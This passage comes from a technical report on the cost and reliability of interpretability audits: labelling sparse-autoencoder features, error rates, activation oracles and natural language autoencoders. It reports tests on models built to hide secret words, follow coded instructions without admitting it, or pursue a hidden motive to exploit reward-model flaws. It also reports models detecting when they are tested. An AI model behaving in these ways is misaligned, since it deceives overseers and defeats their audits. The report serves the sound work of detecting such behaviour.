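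Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use an interpretability agent that tests its own labels with new experiments. Their system has two loops. One searches for features relevant to a question, and the other, FeatureExplainer, refines a feature's label. FeatureExplainer starts from an ordinary label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the audited model, checks whether the feature activates as expected, and scores the label on seven measures, which include versions of detection and fuzzing. It then rewrites the label to improve the lowest scores and repeats the process, for up to four revisions in their experiments. If the tests support two labels with different meanings, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

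In one example, the original label for a Gemma 2 feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French. The explainer had missed this because the French excerpts happened to be about computer problems.

On 26 features, the agent used 13 calls and 16,867 tokens per feature, against one call and 727 tokens for a one-shot label. With GPT-4o-mini, it cost $0.0061 per feature, 34 times as much as the one-shot label, which comes without any checks. For the running example of 5.5 million features, the agent would cost about $34,000, nearly the same as one-shot labels plus fuzzing and detection with the same model. Its cost is that low partly because it checks each label on 24 prompts instead of 100 excerpts, which makes its scores noisier. At 176 seconds per feature, one agent would take 31 years to label all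 the features, and a thousand agents running at once would take 11 days.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that labelling costs less than $0.13 per feature even at the price of a frontier model, GPT-5.4. The same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o-mini, a third of the cost they measured. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is too low by the same factor, the true cost is about $0.41 per feature, and the running example would cost $2.2 million instead of $680,000.

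It is hard to tell from their main result whether refining improves the labels. A refined label ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But four refined labels competed against one original, so a refined label would rank first 80 percent of the time if all five were equally good. With Gemini and Claude, the original and each of the four revisions won between 13 and 27 percent of the time, close to an even split. With GPT-4o-mini, the original won 34 to 39 percent of the time, more often than any single revision. The agent may still help by producing several labels and choosing among them, as Choi and colleagues' method does, but these results don't show that a typical revision is better than the label it started from.

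Writing labels in a small formal language could save money when people read the results. Boggust and colleagues have the explainer write such labels, using separate symbols for an exact phrase, for variants of a word and for a category of meaning. For example, the label for mentions of prison terms combines the category "duration" with the context "prison sentences". The median label is 41 characters long, against 139 for ordinary labels written from similar excerpts. Similar features also get matching labels more often, which should make duplicates easier to spot. On Gemma 2 2B, however, these labels scored lower on detection, at 0.79 against about 0.86.

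### Labelling fewer features

Since the cost grows with the number of features, an auditor can also reduce it by discarding most of them before labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Llama 3.2 1B that are specific to one language. They ran text in 15 languages through the model, counted how often each feature fired in each language, and kept those that fired often in one and much less in the others. They then labelled and scored the remaining 540 features, out of about two million, with Paulo and colleagues' tools. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, the labels would cost about 11 cents and the two scores about $7, compared with more than $25,000 for the whole set.

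The counts also showed that some features fire mainly on English, but the labels for two of them did not mention English. Those labels described conversational fragments and the structural elements of formal writing. The explainer receives only texts on which the feature fires, so it cannot detect that the feature does not fire on French or Thai.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's other loop, FeatureFinder, automates this kind of search. A user asks for features related to a topic, and the agent writes groups of prompts, records activations, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then screens the candidates. For five language families, the tests produced 8,353 candidates, and 69 survived the screening. In three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the same method found four features for harmful content. The screening is cheap compared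 with labelling every feature, but the search depends on the prompts, so it only finds features for topics that someone thought to include.

Jedryszek and Crook tried a filter that doesn't need a topic. They studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins, using a dictionary of 2,048 features. They trained two more dictionaries from different random seeds and kept only the features that reappeared in them, because they expected stable features to be easier to interpret. To test this, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four stretches of protein on which a feature fired strongly, along with one intruder, and asked it to find the intruder. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random guessing.

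Testing all 141 features in the sample cost $28.76, and testing only the 17 stable ones cost $2.94. For the full dictionary, the costs would be about $420 and $43. This tenfold difference overstates the saving because only nine of the 17 features that passed the test were stable, so filtering for stability discards the other eight. Cost per passing feature is a fairer measure, and it fell about fivefold, from $1.69 to $0.33.

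The filter mostly kept features that respond to one amino acid wherever it occurs and lost those that respond to an amino acid only in a particular context. Five of the 17 passing features marked sites where a protein does its chemical work, such as where it binds zinc, and the filter discarded four of them. Context-specific features usually interest an auditor more. A feature for politeness, for example, matters less than one for politeness that hides a refusal to answer.

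The saving also leaves out the cost of the extra dictionaries, which Jedryszek and Crook think was probably more than the $28.76 they were trying to save. The filter makes more sense at a larger scale. Two more sets of wide dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $9,000 in computing. If 12 percent of features survived, as in Boltz-1, fuzzing and detection would cost about $8,000 instead of $70,000. More would probably survive in a language model, since Paulo and Belrose found a 30 percent overlap between two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. Scoring that share would cost about $21,000. In either case, the auditor would save at least $40,000 after paying for the extra dictionaries, but most of the dictionary would remain unlabelled.

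Jedryszek and Crook got better results on the same sample with a simpler filter, which kept features for which at least half of the strong activations fell on the same amino acid. It didn't need a second dictionary, and it left 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed and four of the five for working sites. They came up with the filter after looking at the results, so it needs testing on new features. It may also have done well partly because the judge relied heavily on which amino acids were present. A fixed rule based only on amino acids found the intruder slightly more often than Claude did, at no cost.

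A similar filter for Gemma 2 9B would keep features that fire mostly on one token. It would cost almost nothing, but it would probably discard features that an audit needs. Proteins use only 20 common amino acids, so a feature with a complex role can still fire mostly on one of them. A feature for concealment could fire on thousands of different words, so it would be among the first removed.

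## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

Labels in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline typically score about 0.75 on fuzzing and detection, but an auditor needs to know how often a label would lead them to overlook a dangerous feature and how often it would lead them to investigate a harmless one. The scores don't measure this, because nobody has a list of correct labels to compare with. *DECODE* (2026), which deals with diagnosing faulty labels, identifies the lack of correct labels as an obstacle and adds that different scores can disagree about the same label.

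### Four tests of a label

The third column of the table gives the rank correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between each score and people's ratings of the same labels.

| Test | What the tester does | Correlation with human ratings | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Has a model predict the feature's strength on every token from the label | 0.60 | Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, since testers mostly use texts on which it fires |
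| Detection | Has a model pick out the texts that fit the label | 0.59 | Whether the label identifies the right words within a text |
| Fuzzing | Has a model judge whether marked tokens fit the label | 0.69 | Whether the label identifies the right context for those words |
| Intervention | Strengthens the feature and checks whether the model's output changes as the label predicts | Not measured | What switches the feature on, and effects that appear only in prompts nobody tried |

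People rated only 81 labels on a four-point scale by comparing them with 700 texts, so fuzzing's lead could easily be due to chance. They also couldn't catch errors on texts they weren't shown.

Two features from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B show how much the scores can differ. The label for one, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it doesn't separate the texts where "is" activates the feature from the many where it doesn't. The other feature responds to web addresses that contain a query, and its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of each address would activate the feature.

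Labels written from the strongest activations alone, like the narrow "buffer" label, were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of its weaker activations. An auditor who relies on them will follow fewer false leads but may miss a feature where it is only weakly active.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. An auditor who discards every feature with a low fuzzing score will therefore lose some of the features that most clearly change what the model writes, perhaps including the "reputation" feature in layer 32.

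### Wrong labels with high scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which GPT-4's own assessment treated as well explained. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected phrases that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered them.

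The neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50 percent of the phrases on which the neurons fired (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not have better results (the correlation was −0.1).

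Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is $1 - (1 - 0.001)^5$, or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of tests would not reveal the error.

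They also tested whether the neurons do what the labels imply. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model predicts 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. When they ran such tests on groups of neurons, the groups chosen by label had about as much effect on most tasks as groups chosen at random. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. These were early labels for a small model's neurons, so the percentages don't carry over to today's features, but the weakness of random test texts does.

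Flaws in the test data can raise scores too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The excerpts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. In the excerpts that don't activate it, the marks almost never fall there. A rule that only checks whether the ninth token is marked scored higher than the language models that had read the label. The labels did contain information, though. In simulation tests, which lacked this cue and covered 49 features, the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331, against 0.013 for labels shuffled among the features.

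Even a well-run test can give high scores to features that don't reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features per autoencoder with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, while the smallest models showed a clearer gap. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, and the scores stayed near chance.

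A network with random weights still passes on some of the structure of its input, so its features tend to fire on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label and score. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which Heap and colleagues take as a rough sign of abstraction. Paulo and colleagues did find a large gap in median fuzzing scores between a trained autoencoder (0.76) and a random one (0.55), but the language model in that comparison was trained. Fuzzing can therefore expose a useless autoencoder, but it gives little assurance that the features reflect anything the model learned in training.

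Heap and colleagues recommend running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model as a baseline. In the running example this would at most double the $4,700 computing cost of the wide dictionaries, and a few layers would probably be enough. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to run a baseline. It found that randomised baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a standard suite of benchmarks for whole dictionaries, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. When he repeated the others with new random seeds, the results were noisier than the field had assumed.

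### Labels that name the wrong concept

A label can fit nearly all the texts used to generate it and still misidentify the feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words like "casket". A feature for Morocco turned out to respond to "mor", so it also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Coffins presumably come up much less often than coffee in ordinary text, so a random sample would rarely expose the mistake.

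Another feature, labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. One labeled as climate change fired on over 96 percent of all tokens. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but responded to different words and had different effects when the researchers strengthened them. An auditor who searches the labels for a concept could get all of these features as matches.

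The same study found labels that held up, including one for regret and sadness and one for hypothetical statements. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show which kinds of error occur but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

Testing labels on newly written text, as FeatureExplainer does, can expose wrong labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label refers to web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, but text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

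Near misses, texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, can also refute a label. Paulo and colleagues point out that random inactive texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in one context, because the word rarely appears in them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, selected near misses by similarity and found that they refuted labels more effectively. They also found that labels tended to be too broad and to overlook second meanings. To address this, they broke each label into components and revised it repeatedly, exploring a tree of possible versions.

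The concepts that matter most in an audit may be especially prone to this kind of error. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate "reasoning" features by inserting a few tokens typical of reasoning into text that contained none. Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became more active. A feature that responds to these tokens could still play some part in reasoning, but the paper also tested counterexamples written by a language model, which exposed more false positives.

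Bad labels can distort later work that treats them as correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a judge model compared an explainer model's answers with automatic labels. The researchers reviewed 100 answers that the judge had scored zero. About 27 percent were real mistakes by the explainer, while in 43.5 percent of cases the automatic label was vague or wrong, and in 11 percent the judge's score was wrong. The sample contained only apparent failures, so the share of bad labels overall is probably well below 43.5 percent.

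### What the error rates would mean for Gemma 2 9B

The errors that matter in an audit are those that mislabel a whole feature. An auditor might screen the labels of all 5.5 million features in the running example for signs of concealment. The screen would miss a concealment feature labeled "formal business correspondence". It might also raise a false alarm if a feature for private variables in computer code were labeled "keeping things private".

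All the rates in this example are assumptions. Let 500 of the 5.5 million features matter. Let the detection rate, meaning the share of those 500 that the screen flags, be 80 percent, and let the false alarm rate be 0.5 percent. With $N$ features, of which $m$ matter, a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $a$, the number of flags is

$$d\,m + a\,(N - m) = 0.8 \times 500 + 0.005 \times 5{,}499{,}500 \approx 400 + 27{,}500$$

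The audit flags 400 of the 500 features that matter and raises about 27,500 false alarms, so about one flag in 70 is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the review takes about 4,650 hours, or more than two working years. At an assumed $100 an hour, it costs $465,000, over six times the $70,000 for checking every label by fuzzing and detection.

The table varies one rate at a time. Its last column covers a simpler case, in which a model has a 10 percent chance of having exactly one dangerous feature. It gives the chance that the feature is present when the audit reports nothing, assuming that reviewers correctly dismiss every false alarm. For the first row, this is $0.1 \times 0.2 / (0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9)$, or 2.2 percent.

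| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Found | Missed | False alarms | Hours of review | Remaining risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 400 | 100 | 27,500 | 4,650 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 250 | 250 | 27,500 | 4,625 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 475 | 25 | 27,500 | 4,660 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 400 | 100 | 2,750 | 525 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 400 | 100 | 110,000 | 18,400 | 2.2% |

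False alarms account for nearly all the labour, because harmless features outnumber the important ones by about 11,000 to one. Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 50 percent gives reviewers 150 fewer real features to read, which saves only 25 hours but more than doubles the risk that remains after a clean result. The false alarm rate has no effect on that risk as long as reviewers make no mistakes, but they probably would make some, since about 69 of every 70 flags would be false alarms.

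An 80 percent detection rate may be too high an estimate for wide dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many features with clear meanings fail to fire on text that people judge similar to their usual triggers, and that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. This most directly affects audits that start from a question, because the auditor sees only the features that fire on the chosen texts.

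The false alarm rate is hard to measure precisely with studies of the usual size. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect label scores, aimed for 250 active features per condition. In a sample of 250 harmless features, an auditor should expect about one false alarm at a rate of 0.5 percent and probably none at 0.05 percent. A difference of one false alarm isn't enough to tell the two rates apart reliably, yet the higher rate would add more than 4,100 hours of review. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent, an auditor would have to check about 600 harmless features and find no false alarms.

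### Whether repeated tests lower the errors

Supporters of automated labels can reply that the labels are only a first filter, and that cheap further tests can remove most of the errors before people review the flags. The arithmetic supports this if the tests' errors are independent.

If an interpretability agent retested the 27,900 flagged features and kept 90 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, about 360 real features and 1,375 false alarms would remain. The review would then take about 290 hours instead of 4,650. The retest would cost about $11,400 at 41 cents per feature, the higher of the earlier estimates for such an agent. But the audit would miss 140 of the features that matter instead of 100, because the agent would wrongly reject 40 and retests only what the first filter flagged.

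Running several tests on every feature can lower both kinds of error. With three independent tests at the original rates, and a rule that at least two must flag a feature, the audit would find 448 of the 500 features and raise only about 410 false alarms. The review would take around 140 hours. But if a tenth of a single test's false alarms recur in all three tests, about 3,100 false alarms remain and the review takes nearly 600 hours. Further tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the number of false alarms.

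Shared mistakes are likely when the same model writes and checks the labels, or when every test uses similar texts. For example, asking one model three times whether the label "coffee" fits a random set of excerpts won't show whether the feature also fires on "coffin" if no excerpt contains that word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. Two models from different companies each write labels and test the other's, and the tests use articles that weren't used to write the labels. The tests include random texts on which the feature doesn't fire, plus up to 50 texts per feature on which a similar feature fires.

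Researchers can also test labels by changing the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predict a feature's effect from the weights alone by calculating which next tokens its direction makes more likely. In Gemma 2 9B, about 26 percent of features favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "freezing". To check the predictions, the researchers removed 100 such features per layer in this model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, removing the feature changed the predicted token's score more than removing another feature of similar strength did. The prediction step needs no texts and no language model, so it takes very little compute. It can't help with the other three-quarters of the features, and a favoured group of tokens describes only part of what a feature does.

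Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, repeatedly removes each feature and accumulates evidence that the removal matters. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted features that were accepted by mistake, even when results for different features depend on one another. To accept 400 of 5.5 million features with at most 10 percent accepted by mistake, it requires evidence of about $5{,}500{,}000 / (0.1 \times 400) = 137{,}500$ to one for each. If every experiment doubled the evidence, that would take 18 experiments per feature. The method can show that a feature affects a measured outcome, but not that its label is right.

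Misses are harder to reduce and to count than false alarms. In the original example, the 100 missed features are among nearly 5.5 million that the screen did not flag, or about one in 55,000. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged features would take 167 hours and have less than a 2 percent chance of finding even one miss. An auditor can measure the detection rate only on models where someone already knows the answer, for instance because they planted the behaviour.

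## Training a model to read activations directly

An auditor who labels every feature pays for millions of labels that the audit will never use. Instead, the auditor can train a language model once to take in another model's activations and describe in words what they represent, then run it only on the texts relevant to the audit. This replaces the cost per feature with a one-time training cost for the audited model and a small cost for each description.

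### Readers that answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, set out the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They train a copy of the audited model, the reader, to do this using 16,732 examples written by OpenAI's o1-preview. Each example has an instruction, a conversation that follows it, and a question with its answer. For instance, if the instruction is to imagine being a pirate and the user asks what colour the sky is, the question might be how the assistant will speak. The audited model processes the prompt, the researchers copy its activations from a middle layer into the reader's first layer, and the reader learns to answer "like a pirate".

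A reader that receives the activations of the instruction can take a shortcut by copying the word "pirate" from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations of the user's request, which still contain traces of the instruction because attention carries information from earlier text to later text.

In one test of LatentQA, Llama 3 8B was told to pose as one of 25 scientists who did not appear in the reader's training. GPT-4 correctly named the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often from the reader's answers than from the whole conversation, although the reader had received only the activations of the user's messages. On an easier list that included politicians and fictional characters, the difference was 2.7 points. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code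 and trained model.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the reader on a wider range of tasks so that it could handle questions unlike those in its training. Of about a million examples, some came from Pan and colleagues, and others were yes-or-no questions about sentiment, language or truth. In the rest, the reader had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, a task that needs no written answers and can use any text.

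An activation oracle receives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, and it returns a short answer. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the audited model to the oracle's own:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation after its second layer, and $v_i$ is the activation it reads. The scaling gives the two the same norm, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models, including the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

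### Readers that need no questions

An oracle answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask, and a question can suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026, consists of two copies of the audited model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, cut off at the layer under study, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares NLAs with sparse autoencoders and describes ordinary English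 as replacing the dictionary, which leaves no features to label.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable text, and in early runs some verbalizers gradually began writing gibberish while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start, first training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. This alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also teaches the verbalizer to describe the preceding text, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces biases they haven't identified.

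### The bill for a reader

Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 GPU-hours on H100s and one for Llama 3.3 70B in 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200s. At the $2.50 an hour assumed for the dictionaries, an oracle for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $30 to train if training time scales with the number of weights.

An NLA costs more to train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main training for Gemma 3 27B on 16 H100s for a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400. The same scaling gives about $500 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The warm start could cost more than that because it uses summaries written by another model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write summaries for 500,000 positions. If each summary took 500 input and 100 output tokens,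 they would cost $1,500 in total at list price. Adding the $500 for training gives $2,000, still far less than the roughly $76,000 for training the wide dictionaries, labelling their features and checking the labels by fuzzing and detection.

Running the reader is cheap for a small model. The NLAs released for open models write about 130 tokens per activation. Paulo and colleagues' bills for the larger Llama 3.1 70B imply a price of 39 cents per million output tokens. At that price, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost about 50 cents. Anthropic's own NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so reading the same transcript would cost $75 at Sonnet 4.6's list price. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

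An auditor can also cut costs by reading fewer token positions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations of transcripts that contained injected instructions, lies or hidden words. They then trained a simple ranker that uses each token's place in the conversation. On three of four datasets, reading the top-ranked 5 percent of positions kept 95.8 percent of the success rate of reading them all. However, in each dataset the threat was in a fixed part of the conversation, so the saving may be smaller when the auditor doesn't know where to look.

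Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and read the average once. This worked for facts the model had made up, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, because signs of invention appear in the activations throughout that passage. It worked badly for secret words, which show up mostly at the start of the reply.

### Tests on models with known secrets

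The most direct test on Gemma 2 9B uses 20 copies of the chat version that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each copy hints at a secret word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On copies of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without admitting it, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

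The researchers also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered facts such as a favourite food about 14 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent for an untrained reader. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered them 35 percent of the time.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training method in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), mostly by replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with new ones about the audited model's own reasoning. Oracles they trained for particular detection tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is therefore the simpler choice when the auditor already knows what question to ask and has labelled examples for it.

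Anthropic tested its NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor using NLAs found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the data that had implanted it. Without NLAs, the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

The choice of layer mattered in that test. The output of an NLA from just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while the output of one from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the odd habits the motive caused. Training an NLA for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would cost about $22,500, since they could all share one set of summaries. Bazzani and Mossing found a cheaper option, giving one verbalizer the activations of 28 layers at once. It did about as well as the single-layer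 version or better on their tests, and was better at finding concepts they had inserted in an early layer.

### Fluent answers that the activations don't support

Activations carry much of the recent text, so a reader model can reconstruct that text and answer from it, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. Even if the answer is right, the auditor could have got it from the transcript. The reader model may also guess, and its wrong answers sound as sure as its right ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names. An NLA reading an activation from a text on Korean royal records falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle.

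*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only when the activations contain information that the input doesn't determine. Secrets fine-tuned into the weights meet this condition, so they make a good test. Torrielli and colleagues took copies of a model with different secret words and gave them identical prompts that contained none of those words. The explanations of the activations named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another copy's word at 2.8 percent at most. Since the text was the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations.

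Another test in Bauer and colleagues' benchmark feeds an oracle the activations of identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers change. As a control, they also trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations. The control model did about as well as the oracle, but they ran the control only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would add little to reading the transcript of a model's ordinary behaviour, although it could still help find what fine-tuning had hidden.

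The simplest check is to compare an explanation's claims about the text with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of NLA claims were false and that this share hardly changed during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

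Claims about what the model believes can't be checked against any text. NLA explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. These comparisons suggest that the rate changes in the expected direction, but they can't show whether any single explanation is correct.

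Asking an oracle repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers removes many wrong answers but also loses right ones. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases still had an answer. Out of 100 secrets, the auditor would go from 47 right answers and 53 wrong ones to 18 right, one wrong and 81 blanks. This method suits an auditor following up a suspicion better than one screening for unknown problems.

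Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the errors through training, using Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The explanations became vague when they did this throughout training, but doing it only in 50 extra rounds at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an earlier system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better. An explanation can score high by quoting the text. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for one that read the natural language autoencoder's explanations.

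Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, recovery of secret words kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. An auditor could save most of the training cost by stopping early, but would need tests with known answers to find out what was lost by doing so.

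False alarms still cost more than the readings. In Bazzani and Mossing's test for made-up facts, about 1 percent of readings from honest transcripts wrongly indicated one. For Gemma 2 9B, 100,000 such readings would cost about $5, plus the price of a model to judge them. A person would need 167 hours to check the roughly 1,000 false alarms at ten minutes each, which would cost $16,700 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

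### Whether a reader works on the next model

A reader often works on fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained for. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to such copies without retraining, and Torrielli and colleagues did the same with NLAs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs kept working on lightly fine-tuned copies, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. When the researchers fed in the difference between the copy's activations and the original's, the explanations named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. They were worse than the best model-diffing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. Most of these copies differ from the original in one narrow respect, and Karvonen and colleagues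 caution that a developer's full post-training changes much more.

A new model trained from scratch needs a new or adapted reader because its internals won't match the old model's. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that readers can interpret other models' activations, but that a model explains its own internals better than a different model does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* mentions a proposal for one shared reader with a small adapter for each model, which would reduce the recurring cost to that of the adapter.

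For now, the training cost recurs with each new base model, though fine-tuned releases of that model can share a reader. The tests also need updating as models become more capable. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's age group, native language or period more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself, which made these traits useful tests of hidden knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer them much better from the text alone, so auditing a model that capable would require tests based on other things it represents but can't report.

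## Explaining circuits, by hand and with agents

A label or a reader can show that a model represents something, but not what the model does with it. To learn that, an auditor has to explain a circuit, and researchers have mostly done this by hand, one behaviour at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists about ten behaviours explained this way, including comparing numbers, completing acronyms and matching verbs to their subjects. Papers on this work usually leave out the guesses and failed tests that led to the final explanation, so outsiders can only estimate the hours it took.

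### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

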